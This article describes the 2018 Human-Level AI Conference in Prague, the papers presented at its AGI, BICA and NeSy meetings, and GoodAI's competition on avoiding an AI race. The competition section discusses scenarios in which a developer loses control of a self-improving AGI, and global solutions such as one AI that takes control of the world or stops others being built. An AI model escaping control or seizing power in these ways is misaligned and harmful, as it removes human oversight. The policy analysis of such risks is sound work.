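# The Human-Level AI Conference 2018 in Prague

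## What the conference was, who organised it and why

The Human-Level AI Conference (HLAI 2018) was a meeting in Prague from 22 to 25 August 2018 for people who wanted to build machines with human-level general intelligence. It brought together three existing research meetings: the conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-18), the conference on Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA 2018) and the workshop on Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (NeSy'18). Tarek Besold, an AI researcher then at City, University of London, devised the joint format. The local host, the Czech company GoodAI, added talks for a wider audience and two panels, one about investing in general AI and one about the risks of a race to build it.

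### Narrow AI, general AI and human-level AI

Nearly all the AI that people used in 2018 was narrow AI, meaning AI for one kind of task. Olga Afanasjeva, GoodAI's chief operating officer, gave the example of AlphaGo Zero in an interview with Velinger (2018), *Prague meeting brings together top researchers in artificial intelligence*. This Google DeepMind program had taught itself the board game Go without studying human games, and it played better than the version that had beaten the world's top player. However, its skill did not easily carry over to other tasks.

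Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and act across many kinds of task. Human-level AI is AI that can do the range of intellectual work a person can. The two differ in principle, since a system could be general and still much less intelligent than a person, but people at the Prague conference often treated them as one thing. In *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018*, for example, GoodAI's founder Marek Rosa (2018) was pleased to have met so many people interested in "general AI / human-level AI".

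Few researchers worked on AGI, which is much of the reason they had their own meetings. Afanasjeva said that researchers in narrow AI still greatly outnumbered them, although she saw more groups turning to the problem. According to the organisers of AGI-18, the founders of AI in the mid-twentieth century wanted to build thinking machines, but this proved so hard that for decades most of their successors worked on specific, tightly limited tasks. The AGI meetings were for those who wanted to return to the original goal. The organisers thought AI's growing commercial success made the meetings more necessary, presumably because money draws researchers towards whatever already works.

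Iklé, Franz and colleagues (2018) were hopeful in their preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, the volume of AGI-18 papers, suggesting that 2018 might count as the year AGI went mainstream. Their evidence was thin: a new online course at MIT, some magazine articles, a television segment, and the humanoid robot Sophia's citizenship. They also dismissed the AI behind the enthusiasm at the time as advanced versions of classic statistics and machine learning.

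In February, Besold (2018) circulated the *Call for Papers for AGI'18, BICA'18, and NeSy'18*, whose terms suited people with a long-range goal. AGI-18 would accept work on almost any topic, from robotics to philosophy, provided that each paper contributed specifically to the development of AGI. BICA went further and welcomed "ambitious ideas, regardless of their immediate practical value or solid empirical justification". Reviewers who require neither usefulness nor strong evidence will accept some bold ideas early, but they will also accept some bad ones.

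### Three meetings and a joint format

The AGI series, run by the Artificial General Intelligence Society, was holding its eleventh conference. It was the broadest of the three, covering work on general intelligence as a whole, using any method.

BICA had met every year since 2010. Its subject was the cognitive architecture, a fixed design that combines parts for memory, perception, learning and decision-making and is meant to produce many mental abilities in one system. BICA researchers based their designs on findings about people and animals from psychology and neuroscience, and they interpreted "biological" broadly enough to include linguistics, ethics and the study of storytelling.

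NeSy began in Edinburgh in 2005. Its members combine neural networks, which learn from data, with logic or other explicit symbols. The argument for this in 2018 was that a complete AI would need both. Deep neural networks had become excellent at recognising images and speech and at playing Go and chess, but symbolic systems still usually handled planning, abstraction and explanation. NeSy's organisers wanted to connect the two approaches.

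Besold first put the series together in New York in 2016. The New School, a university in Manhattan, hosted that edition from 16 to 19 July, and a fourth event, a workshop on AI and cognition, also took part. The conference was timed to mark sixty years since the Dartmouth meeting of 1956, usually treated as the start of the field, and to follow the International Joint Conference on AI, a large general conference that had finished in the same city the day before. The organisers of HLAI 2016 said they wanted a meeting point for research communities that shared a goal but seldom worked together, and spoke of "bridging the social and conceptual gaps between individual people, groups, and communities".

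The Prague conference followed much the same plan as HLAI 2016 in New York. There, each event kept its own programme and registrations, and everyone came together for keynote lectures and a reception, according to the information HLAI 2016 gave participants. The three meetings in Prague shared keynote speakers, but each had its own chair and call for papers. AGI-18 published its papers as a Springer book, and NeSy sent its full papers to a journal of applied logic. The joint format was meant to let researchers attend sessions at the other meetings, but they didn't have to write for those meetings or pass their review. The computer science bibliography dblp lists only the New York and Prague editions in its entry for the series, *Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence (HLAI)*.

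The conference was already two years old when GoodAI hosted it in Prague. *HLAI Conference*, GoodAI's page on the event, credits Besold with creating it and describes GoodAI as the local host, which contributed the Future of AI track (the talks for a wider audience) and the two panels. Iklé and colleagues likewise thanked Besold for the vision and GoodAI for planning and local organisation. Rosa and the Czech press wrote that GoodAI had organised the conference, which could be misread as meaning that GoodAI founded it.

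Besold was general chair. Ben Goertzel represented AGI, Alexei Samsonovich BICA and Artur d'Avila Garcez NeSy. Daria Hvizdalova was local chair, and Afanasjeva led the work inside GoodAI.

### GoodAI and its reasons for hosting

GoodAI grew out of Keen Software House, a Prague computer game studio founded by Rosa, who started out as a programmer. The studio's best-known title, *Space Engineers*, had sold more than 2.5 million copies by 2018. Rosa began a research project on general AI inside the studio in January 2014 and announced it as a sister company in July 2015. In *Announcing GoodAI*, Rosa (2015) put his own investment at $10 million.

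Rosa wanted to build an AI as adaptable as a person. Its makers could then tell it to improve itself, and he expected it to take over the work of invention from then on. GoodAI's results in 2015 were much more modest. One program had learned a simple bat-and-ball game from the pixels on the screen and a reward signal. Another could finish a maze game in which the reward came only after a series of actions. GoodAI also released Brain Simulator, a free tool with which anyone could design an artificial brain. Rosa planned to put such brains into his games, where he hoped millions of players would train them.

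By 2018 GoodAI had a team of about twenty researchers and had also begun to pay for outside work. In February 2017 it launched the General AI Challenge, a prize competition for which it pledged $5 million over the following years, according to GoodAI's *About*. Several speakers on one of the Prague panels came from the competition's second round, which was about how to avoid a dangerous race to build AI.

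Afanasjeva gave mostly practical reasons for hosting the conference. She said it was better for everyone to meet in one place than in many, and Prague made sense because GoodAI was already there. She also told Velinger that people designing learning algorithms need to look at the problem from several sides, because the work draws on psychology, neuroscience and economics. Her own degrees were in Czech and fine arts and in public policy.

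Writing five days after the conference ended, Rosa mostly praised the mix of participants, who came from large technology companies, universities, international organisations and start-ups, each with its own approach to general AI. He was also happy with the press coverage. Both accounts were written by the hosts within a week of their own event, so it is no surprise that they are positive. But they fit how GoodAI was spending its money at the time, which was on trying to bring a scattered field together around a problem too large for twenty people.

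GoodAI ran the conference on a non-profit basis. Its sponsors and partners included Facebook, Microsoft, the digital laboratory of the carmaker Škoda, the drug company MSD, the City of Prague, the Czech Technical University and SingularityNET, a project to combine AGI with blockchain technology. AGI-18 listed its five sponsors separately, and its chair, Goertzel, belonged to three of them: SingularityNET, Hanson Robotics and the OpenCog Foundation.

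GoodAI still gives general AI as its long-term goal, but its work has changed a great deal. By February 2024 it was adding long-term memory to GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, and developing a game, *AI People*, whose characters run on language models. Players have not had access to the game since April 2025, as GoodAI announced at the time. Much of the company's recent effort has gone into drones. Rosa (2025), in *Prometheus*, wrote that four engineers had spent four months on two prototypes that could fly indoors without a pilot, and that GoodAI was turning the project into a separate business, GoodAI Swarm Robotics.

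A language model steers the drone. It receives a goal and a written description of what the camera sees, and responds with commands such as "take off" or "move to this point", which ordinary control software on the drone carries out. In June 2026 GoodAI (2026) announced a second prototype, which it said could explore and scan a building without a pilot, satellite positioning or a radio signal. The company also sought fire brigades and inspection firms to test it. GoodAI's product page, *Prometheus*, however, describes the system as still in alpha and leaves drones that each carry their own language model to the last of three development phases. The company is also open to defence customers.

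### The four days in Prague

GoodAI counted more than 500 attendees and more than 40 expert speakers. The attendance figure covers the whole event, including public sessions, so it is a poor guide to how many people were doing research on general AI. The speaker count probably leaves out many of those who presented papers, since AGI-18 alone had nineteen talks and ten posters. *Světoví experti se v Praze budou zabývat bezpečností samostatně uvažující umělé inteligence*, published in the Czech weekly Technický týdeník before the event, billed it as the world's largest conference on general AI and listed three venues: the mechanical engineering faculty of the Czech Technical University, the National Library of Technology and the Hybernia Theatre.

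AGI-18 opened on Wednesday 22 August. AGI-18's *Schedule* (2018) lists a two-hour morning tutorial on intrinsic motivation, the drives that make an agent explore without an external reward. Posters followed at one o'clock. At four, Joscha Bach, a designer of cognitive architectures, led a panel on machine consciousness. It replaced a workshop on AI in space that the organisers had cancelled two weeks earlier. The first talks began at five. Speakers had fifteen minutes each and formed a panel at the end of their session.

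NeSy ran on Thursday and Friday, with extra time for discussion after the papers, as its organisers had promised in their call (NeSy, 2018). BICA also met on those days, though Besold's announcement gives its dates as 23 and 24 August in one place and 22 to 24 August in another. AGI-18 meanwhile held a late-morning session on cognitive architectures and an evening session on modelling and on how to test a general intelligence.

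Friday was the busiest day. AGI-18 began at nine with sessions on philosophy and the social sciences, followed by Josef Urban's keynote on mathematics that computers can understand, and ended in the afternoon with vision, language and deep learning. The public part opened the same day, and the panels on investment and the AI race most likely took place then. Technický týdeník reported that the public part lasted two days, Friday and Saturday, whereas Iklé and colleagues described the Future of AI track as a single day after the main sessions. The two accounts agree if the panels met on Friday and the general talks followed on Saturday.

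Afanasjeva's description of Saturday 25 August supports that reading. One block of talks, on AI inspired by nature, included Irina Higgins of DeepMind, who was applying findings from neuroscience to AI design, and Ryota Kanai, whose Tokyo company Araya hoped to reach AGI through artificial consciousness. Another block, on how systems learn, included Tomas Mikolov of Facebook AI Research, who gave two talks in Prague, a detailed one for scientists and one for a general audience.

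## The research presented at the AGI, BICA and NeSy meetings

The organisers of AGI-18 accepted 19 of 52 submissions as talks and another ten as posters, and the volume edited by Iklé and colleagues includes all 29. At least two members of the programme committee reviewed each paper. Authors had to remove their names from the papers they submitted for review, a new requirement that year, according to AGI-18's *Call for Papers*. Anonymity probably helped only a little in a field this small. Ten of the 19 talks had at least one author on the programme committee, and reviewers must have recognised many of the projects.

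The five sessions had two talks on algorithms, three on cognitive architectures, four on modelling and evaluation, four on philosophy, social science and knowledge acquisition, and six on vision, language and deep learning. One speaker described a robot's associative memory. Jeremy Turner and Steve DiPaola used Kant's idea of the sublime to describe the limits of what an AGI agent could contemplate. Rafal Rzepka, one of the volume's four editors, wrote in Hokkaido University's *AGI 2018* (2018) that handling such a variety of papers was hard but fulfilling. The researchers shared a goal but hardly any methods, so it is difficult to say whether one paper improved on another.

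The editors wrote their preface in June, and it is not a reliable record of what happened in August. It lists the space workshop, which the organisers later cancelled. It also lists a blockchain workshop, an AI safety symposium and a demonstration session, none of which appears in the schedule AGI-18 published later.

### Three papers from AGI-18

Anyone trying to build a general intelligence needs some way to tell whether one machine has more of it than another. Ondřej Vadinský, of the University of Economics in Prague, worked on a test for this in the volume edited by Iklé and colleagues. The test starts from a definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. As a formula, it reads:

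Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game. V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sum runs over all environments, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

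Suppose there are only two games, a simple one of 2 bits with a weight of 1/4 and a harder one of 5 bits with a weight of 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simple game and 0.2 in the hard one scores 0.2 + 0.006, about 0.21. An agent that earns 0.4 in the simple game and 1 in the hard one scores 0.1 + 0.031, about 0.13. The first agent scores higher because the formula gives so much weight to simple environments.

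Nobody can calculate this score for a real agent, since no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. Legg and Joel Veness therefore devised an approximation, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) test. They generated N random programs, let the agent interact with each one, and averaged the rewards:

AIQ(π) = (1/N) × Σ V̂(π, pᵢ)

V̂ is the agent's average reward in a single run of program pᵢ. The weights are no longer needed because random generation already produces short programs more often than long ones. In the example, the simple game should come up eight times as often as the hard one. If nine draws produce the simple game eight times and the hard one once, the first agent averages 0.73 and the second 0.47, the same ratio as before.

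The random programs that the AIQ test uses as games are often poor tests of an agent. They are written in a language with ten one-character instructions. In the program `%.,#`, the first character picks a random symbol, the second outputs it as the reward, the third reads the agent's action and the last ends the program. The agent's action can't affect the reward, so the program can't be used to distinguish a clever agent from a stupid one.

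Vadinský searched a sample of 200,000 programs for patterns like this. About 17% of them always gave random rewards. Another 34% gave rewards that depended on the agent's action in a trivial way, for example by adding one to the action and returning the result as the reward. Many programs also contained pointless code, which made them look more complex than they were. Vadinský wrote filters that removed some of this code and rejected many of the random-reward programs, whose share fell to 4%. The share of trivial programs rose to 41%.

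With the new sample, average AIQ scores rose by 8.7 points in runs of 100,000 interactions. Vadinský treated this as evidence that the filter worked, but it is weak evidence. If random rewards average out to zero, cutting their share from 17% to 4% should raise an agent's mean score by about 16%, even if the test is no better at separating good agents from bad ones. Checking whether the ranking of agents became more reliable would have been more informative. Even removing pointless code changed the scores slightly, so results from the new version are not comparable with old ones.

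The test also had a problem with reproducibility. Earlier that year, Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, had tried to reproduce Legg and Veness's results. Four simpler agents scored much as they had originally, but MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of Hutter's theoretical ideal agent, did not.

Bach and Katherine Gallagher worked on building a mind. In Bach's cognitive architecture, MicroPsi 2, recognising an object means running a script of checks, which end in sensor readings. Earlier versions of MicroPsi needed a central program to run the script and backtrack when a check failed. In *Request Confirmation Networks in MicroPsi 2*, Bach and Gallagher (2018) replaced that program with a network in which each step exchanges messages only with its immediate neighbours.

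A script can run without any unit storing the whole plan. For example, a script for making tea might have two steps: boil the water, then pour it. The script's top unit sends a request to both steps. "Boil" sends "pour" a message that stops it from starting. "Pour" sends a message back that stops "boil" from reporting success to the top unit, because the tea isn't made until the water is poured. Once the water has boiled, "pour" is no longer blocked and begins. When it succeeds, it sends a confirmation to the top unit. A step that is still working sends a "wait" message. If the top unit receives neither "wait" nor a confirmation, it treats the script as a failure.

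Bach and Gallagher demonstrated the idea on handwritten arithmetic. Ordinary software cut a camera image into separate symbols, and a small neural network classified each one as a digit or one of four arithmetic operators. Another ordinary program then built the request confirmation network from those symbols. When the network ran, its lowest units operated a simple calculator.

If the classifier read every symbol correctly and the sum made sense, the answer was right. This shows that such a network can run a script without a central controller and work alongside a neural classifier. However, the network learned nothing about arithmetic and did not assemble its own script. Bach and Gallagher left both tasks to later work, so the demonstration did not address the hardest part of the problem.

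In *Cumulative Learning With Causal-Relational Models*, Thórisson and Talbot (2018) wanted an agent that keeps adding to its knowledge throughout its life without overwriting what it already knows. Its knowledge consists of many small models of the form "A leads to B". Each model works in both directions. If the agent sees A, it predicts B. If it wants B, it makes A a sub-goal and looks for another model that leads to A, repeating this until it reaches an action it can take.

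The agent starts with a small "seed" of knowledge, which must contain at least one goal, one available action, and models connecting these to things it can observe or change. It then improves its models by trial:

- **After a correct prediction**, it drafts a more general version by dropping some of the conditions.
- **After a wrong prediction**, it drafts a narrower version for the circumstances in which the old one failed.
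- **When several models often run in a chain**, it can compress them into one to save computation.

The agent keeps the drafts in a separate set and checks what each would have predicted. It adopts a draft only if the draft does better than the existing model or, if the draft is compressed, at least as well.

Thórisson and Talbot argued that using models in both directions, to predict events and to choose actions, pushes an agent towards real causes. If A causes both B and C, which always appear together, the model "B leads to C" predicts well. But an agent that tries to get rid of C by removing B will fail and discard that model. It will keep "A leads to C" because acting on A works.

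This is a good argument, but it only works if the agent can remove B. Thórisson and Talbot themselves pointed out that an agent can change only a small fraction of a complex world, and a false model that it never acts on could last indefinitely. They also defined a causal relation as any reliable, repeatable regularity. By that definition "B leads to C" would count as causal, which is the conclusion their example is supposed to avoid.

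The paper was theoretical and contained no new experiment. It cited earlier systems that had learned complex tasks and some language by observation, and left open how general the method was and how well it would scale. Thórisson continued the work in *Cumulative Learning* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2019), written with Pei Wang, another AGI-18 author.

### BICA and the Common Model of Cognition

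By 2018 researchers had designed many cognitive architectures, mostly without building on one another's work. The Common Model of Cognition was an attempt to write down what the main designs shared. John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom, who had each spent years on such architectures, proposed it in 2017 under the name "standard model of the mind".

The model has five parts. Perception takes in information, and a motor part controls action. Declarative memory stores facts, and procedural memory stores skills as rules for what to do in a given situation. Working memory links the other parts and holds what the mind is currently dealing with. About every 50 milliseconds, procedural memory compares its rules with what is in working memory and selects one action.

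When somebody asks what three plus four is, for example, perception puts the question into working memory. A rule then retrieves the answer, "seven", from declarative memory into working memory, and another rule triggers the motor part to speak. On this view, all complex thought consists of long sequences of such small steps.

Lebiere edited BICA's post-conference volume with Samsonovich. According to dblp's *9th BICA 2018*, twelve of the volume's papers name the model in their titles. Several proposed adding emotion, metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), episodic memory (memory of particular events), language or social abilities. Rosenbloom co-wrote the papers on emotion and metacognition. Oscar Romero worked towards a formal description of the model, and Zoe Steine-Hanson, Natalie Koh and Andrea Stocco used large brain datasets to refine it.

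Work like that of Steine-Hanson and colleagues matters most here, because a shared model is useful only while people agree on it. Adding emotion extends the model to more of the mind but gives researchers more to disagree about. Data from outside the architectures could help them decide which additions belong in the model.

The Common Model papers made up about a tenth of the volume. The others included papers on compressors for gas filling stations, automatic regulators in nuclear power plants, one-time passwords, the Russian labour market and the legal protection of foreign software in Israel. A paper on the condition of reinforced concrete shells in nuclear reactor buildings appears in the middle of the Common Model papers.

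These papers may be sound engineering, but they have no obvious connection with cognitive architectures, so the editors cannot have applied a strict test of relevance. More likely, the volume also served as a place for staff of the National Research Nuclear University in Moscow, known as MEPhI, to publish. According to BICA Society's *BICA 2018*, Samsonovich worked at MEPhI as well as at George Mason University in the United States. One paper in the volume is about physics teaching at MEPhI. The call's openness to ambitious ideas doesn't explain the engineering papers, since work on a gas compressor is not speculative.

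BICA's second book, *Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures 2018*, was a Springer volume of 47 papers edited by Samsonovich. Its stated scope was methods and theories for building humanlike general intelligence or understanding the human mind, which was closer to the meeting's name than the first book's. A paper in "the BICA proceedings" could therefore be in either of two books with quite different scopes.

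### NeSy and the shared keynotes

In City, University of London's *NeSy18, 23-24 Aug 2018* (2018), the NeSy organisers said their workshop had drawn a record number of participants, but gave no figure. They accepted late papers until 1 August, three weeks before the workshop. Besold (2018) explained in *2nd Call for Papers* that these would need a second, in-depth review before they could go into the journal volume. This sensibly let people present new work without lowering the standard for publication.

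Neural networks are technically difficult to combine with logic because they learn through many small adjustments, each of which makes their answers slightly less wrong. In classical logic a statement is either true or false, so when a network breaks a rule, the result doesn't show which small adjustment would help.

Luciano Serafini, an invited speaker, had developed Logic Tensor Networks with d'Avila Garcez as a way round this. The method represents each object as a list of numbers and each concept, such as "cat", as a small neural network that takes those numbers and returns a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Rules then have degrees of truth too. One standard definition gives "if P then Q" the value 1 − P + Q, capped at 1.

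One example is the rule that all cats are animals. If the system rates a picture 0.9 for "cat" and only 0.4 for "animal", the rule has a value of 1 − 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.5. Raising "animal" to 0.8 raises the rule's value to 0.9. Training adjusts the networks to make the rules and the labelled examples, taken together, as true as possible. A person can therefore teach the system something general by writing a rule instead of collecting thousands of pictures.

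A system can satisfy the rule perfectly by rating nothing as a cat, because the rule is only about cats. Labelled examples of cats prevent this, so rules can reduce the need for data but can't replace it. Because the method treats truth as a matter of degree, a trained system may also break a rule occasionally, which would be a serious drawback where people want logic for its guarantees.

The June preface listed seven shared keynote speakers, including Mikolov, Dileep George of the AI company Vicarious, and Thomas Parr, a neuroscientist at University College London. Two of them, Hava Siegelmann and Paul Smolensky, were also on NeSy's list of invited speakers.

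Siegelmann was running the Lifelong Learning Machines programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Most neural networks learn during a training phase and then stop. If they are later trained on a new task, they tend to forget the old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The programme funded research on machines that could keep learning while in use. Thórisson and Talbot had the same aim, but Siegelmann's programme had far more money and drew more on neuroscience.

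Smolensky, of Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft Research, had worked since the 1980s on how a neural network could represent structure. A network that simply adds up the number lists for "dogs", "chase" and "cats" gets the same total for "cats chase dogs". Smolensky's solution, the tensor product representation, first multiplies each word's list by another list that stands for its role in the sentence. Leaving out the verb, the sentence becomes:

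T = (dogs ⊗ subject) + (cats ⊗ object)

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. If the lists for the two roles are at right angles and have length one, multiplying T by "subject" gives back exactly "dogs". The network can then store a sentence as numbers and still recover who did what. The drawback is size, since a word of 100 numbers and a role of 10 produce a table of 1,000. Logic Tensor Networks solve one part of NeSy's problem by letting rules guide learning, and tensor products solve another by giving a network a sentence-like structure to reason about.

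Urban's keynote was for AGI-18 only. Its title, which begins "No one shall drive us from the semantic AI paradise", adapts a famous remark about set theory by the mathematician David Hilbert.

### The three series since 2018

All three series were still active in 2026. The nineteenth AGI conference was due to meet in San Francisco and online from 27 to 30 July, according to the AGI Society's *Events*. The society claims more than 500 participants a year in *The 19th Annual AGI Conference*, but that figure includes people watching online, so it is of little use for measuring growth since Prague.

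Many of the same people are still involved. Goertzel, Bach and Thórisson all gave keynotes at the 2025 conference in Reykjavik, and Samsonovich co-authored a paper there on detecting intentions in dialogue with neural networks. Vadinský's subject in 2018, measuring machine intelligence, was also still open, and another 2025 paper discussed whether a satisfactory measure is possible. Both papers are listed in dblp's *18th AGI 2025*.

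BICA planned its seventeenth meeting for 9 to 12 September 2026 in Mérida, Mexico. Since Prague it had moved between the Americas, Asia and Europe. Its entry conditions remained generous. BICA Society's *BICA 2026* invited papers on any topic in AI, cognitive modelling, brain science and related areas, and let each author submit as many as they liked if each paper had its own registration, which gives the organisers a financial reason to accept papers.

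NeSy has changed the most. By its nineteenth edition, held in Santa Cruz, California, in September 2025, the Prague workshop had become a full conference with its own proceedings. Gilpin, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2025) edited these as *Proceedings of The 19th International Conference on Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning*. The twentieth was planned for Lisbon from 1 to 4 September 2026, with a separate track for industry. Stepanova (2026), in *CFP*, asked for papers on systems already in use, including ones that make large language models more reliable by combining them with symbolic reasoning. This aim is much more practical than human-level AI, and it probably explains some of NeSy's growth, since companies can use a more reliable language model straight away.

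The joint format seems to have ended in Prague, since no third HLAI conference appears in dblp or any other known record. In 2026 the three series chose three different cities, and NeSy and BICA scheduled their meetings five days apart on opposite sides of the Atlantic.

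## The AI race competition and the debate on safety

Much of the safety debate in Prague grew out of GoodAI's General AI Challenge, a prize competition. In its second round, Solving the AI Race, entrants were asked for ways to avoid two dangers. Developers competing to build powerful AI may neglect safety or ignore safety agreements to use the technology sooner. Whoever wins the race may also keep the benefits for a small group instead of sharing them with most of humanity.

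GoodAI had an interest in the answers because it was a small competitor in the race to build general AI. Before the round opened, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership of GoodAI called for more trust between developers and better incentives to cooperate. They also wanted people to avoid fearmongering about AI, because it could lead to overregulation.

### The competition and its winners

The round ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018. In *Solving the AI Race finalists*, Rosa (2018) reported 194 registrations from 41 countries and 59 submissions. According to GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*, entries could be a policy, a framework for analysing the race, a roadmap, or even a proposal for a better way to approach the problem.

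GoodAI's staff read everything and gave the judges an anonymous shortlist. GoodAI named five judges: Danit Gal of Keio University, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, Virginia Dignum of TU Delft, Rodolfo Rosini of the investment firm Zeroth.ai, and Rosa himself. They scored each entry from 0 to 3 on five criteria:

- impact, or how much it could improve humanity's chances of a good future
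- feasibility
- acceptance, or how likely the people involved were to agree to it
- integrity, meaning that it was ethical and ideally put nobody at a disadvantage
- novelty

The judges scored the entries separately, then met to choose the winners of the $15,000. *Solving the AI Race Finalists* (Worley, 2018) lists three top prizes of $3,000 each, awarded to Kesavan Athimoolam, for a paper on mitigating the problems of the race; Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger; and Ehrik Aldana. The runners-up, with $2,000 each, were David Klimek, for a risk management framework; Gordon Worley; and the team of Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho, who proposed a guild of AI engineers. GoodAI's later results page lists Klimek twice, once with Denkenberger's biography.

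The judges concluded that no entry was a complete and robust solution. This is unsurprising, since the rules invited frameworks and roadmaps as well as solutions, and GoodAI mainly wanted a wide range of ideas at this stage. The winners included a freelancer, a business consultant and a screenwriter. GoodAI mentions no job at a large AI company in any of their biographies, although the winners hoped to change how such companies behave.

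### Three winning entries

Even if one laboratory learns to build a safe AI, people are still in danger from a careless laboratory elsewhere. In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger used the term "local solution" for a method that makes one particular AI safe, and "global solution" for one that covers every AI on Earth. They sorted global solutions into four groups: a world without advanced AI, one AI that prevents the creation of others, many AIs that police each other, and humans who become part of the AI.

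They were sceptical about several of their own options. Enforcing a ban would take something close to a world government, and they thought countries would accept one only after a spectacular accident. Closing the world's 200 or so chip factories might slow progress, but there were probably enough computers already. Using the first powerful AI to take control of the world would give everyone a reason to militarise AI.

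The distinction between local and global solutions is useful because it raises an awkward question for every other entry: what happens to a developer who refuses to take part? Turchin and Denkenberger had no good answer either, because a ban needs a world government, and a single AI that controls all the others would itself be a world government.

Aldana (2018), in *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, asked when two countries, most likely the United States and China, would keep an agreement to develop AI safely. Each can honour the agreement or cheat by running a secret project of its own. If both honour it, each country's payoff is:

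(its share × chance of beneficial AI × benefit) − (chance of harmful AI × harm)

In one of Aldana's examples, the benefit is 10 and the harm is 9. The joint effort has a 90% chance of producing beneficial AI and a 10% chance of producing harmful AI. The two countries split the benefit equally but each bears the full harm, so each gets 4.5 − 0.9 = 3.6. A secret project has even odds of benefit and harm, so it adds 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 to the cheating country's payoff, raising it to 4.1. The honest country gets none of the extra benefit but bears the extra risk, so its payoff falls to 3.6 − 4.5 = −0.9. If both cheat, each gets 4.1 − 4.5 = −0.4.

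This is a game of Chicken, in which each side wants to cheat only if the other doesn't. With other numbers, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side is tempted to cheat whatever the other does, or Deadlock, where both would rather have no agreement. Aldana hoped for a Stag Hunt, where neither side wants to cheat on an honest partner, and argued that governments should work out which game they are in before choosing a strategy.

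Aldana didn't point this out, but the formulas imply that a country's gain from cheating on an honest partner is just the value of its secret project, 0.5 in the example, regardless of its share of the joint benefit. A country promised 90% of the benefit has as much reason to cheat as one promised 10%, because the cheat keeps its share. The obvious remedy is to expel cheats, but this only works if somebody detects the secret project. In the example, an expelled cheat would lose 4.5 and end up with −0.4, instead of the 3.6 it could get honestly.

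Aldana's proposal to persuade leaders that AI could be catastrophic works better. If leaders put the harm at 11 instead of 9, the secret project is worth −0.5 and they no longer gain by cheating. A later game model from the research organisation RAND similarly suggests that states will keep accelerating until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks.

Aldana's account of the Stag Hunt also contains a mistake. In a real Stag Hunt, each side should cooperate only if it expects the other to, so cooperation depends on trust. In Aldana's numerical example, a country facing a cheat gets about −4.9 if it stays honest and −10.1 if it cheats too, so it should stay honest whatever the other country does. The formulas can produce a real Stag Hunt only if the secret project is worth less than zero, which makes it better to stay honest with an honest partner, but more than the joint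 project, which makes it better to cheat a cheat. The joint project would then also have a negative value, so the agreement wouldn't be worth signing.

Aldana acknowledged other limits. The model has only two countries, which choose once, and nobody can measure the probabilities accurately.

In *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation*, Worley considered companies instead of countries. Two companies each spend $1 trillion to develop AGI for a market worth $4 trillion. If one finishes first, it takes the whole market and makes $3 trillion, while the other loses $1 trillion. If they tie, each makes $1 trillion. They could agree to tie and spend the time on safety, but each company would end up $2 trillion better off by secretly racing than by keeping the agreement, whether or not its rival keeps it.

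Worley therefore proposed a self-regulatory organisation, like those American doctors and lawyers use to set their own professional standards. It would inspect companies, share discoveries among them and punish those that raced. The penalties would have to exceed $2 trillion. Worley admitted that this might require governments, and that the military might be racing too.

The $2 trillion figure holds only if the organisation catches every company that races. If it catches only half, the penalty has to exceed $4 trillion, which is more than the whole market is worth. A voluntary body could hardly collect that from a company that has just built AGI.

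A bigger problem is that each company in Worley's table earns $1 trillion whether both race or both cooperate. Racing doesn't hurt the companies as a group, because the harm from unsafe AGI falls on everyone else. They would therefore have no financial reason to set up an organisation with the power to fine them trillions. Worley saw that the companies' incentives conflicted with humanity's interests, but this conflict is an argument for regulation from outside the industry.

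### What happened to the entries

Yampolskiy invited the winners to submit their papers to a special issue of the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing* on coordination and strategy for artificial superintelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger's entry appeared there in February 2019 as *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019). Brian Patrick Green, of an applied ethics centre at Santa Clara University, had joined as third author, and the four groups of solutions were unchanged.

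Worley had published his idea in March 2018, before the competition closed, as *Avoiding AI Races Through Self-Regulation*. In October he posted a preprint that referred to the special issue, and in November he posted a second version, *Avoiding AGI Races Through Self-Regulation* (2018). Aldana's essay came out in the *Yale Review of International Studies*.

In September GoodAI produced its own roadmap, *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (GoodAI, 2018), which follows an imaginary company, C1, through three scenarios. In one, C1 fears that its rivals are catching up, releases its AGI before testing it properly and loses control of it. If the AGI improves itself slowly enough, C1 and others may form a safety consortium and regain control. In another, developers take safety seriously and either join a worldwide body, "United AI", or work in secret, which could end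 in a monopoly or a war between AGIs. In the last, companies learn to cooperate on safety as narrow AI gradually becomes general.

GoodAI concluded that cooperation was one of the keys to a good outcome, and that finding the right incentives for it was still one of the biggest challenges. Aldana and Worley had already started from that problem in their entries. The roadmap added little to those entries because it gives no probabilities and doesn't explain why C1 would join a consortium while ahead.

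Rosa had said the next round of the challenge would probably use measurable targets and test the solutions' robustness. GoodAI did not announce such a round in its research posts up to January 2019, which cover a trial survey at the conference, a governance workshop with Frank and Virginia Dignum, and an ethical framework for AI. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that competition between the United States and China will intensify as AGI gets closer.

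### The panel and the question of publication

Five of the prize winners came to Prague for the panel on the AI race and its effects on society, held on Friday 24 August. Nine other speakers joined them, including the judges Dignum and Yampolskiy, Alison Lowndes of the chip company NVIDIA, and Hava Siegelmann of DARPA. The preface to the AGI-18 volume mentions a planned symposium called "AI Safety and Societal Impacts", which was probably this panel.

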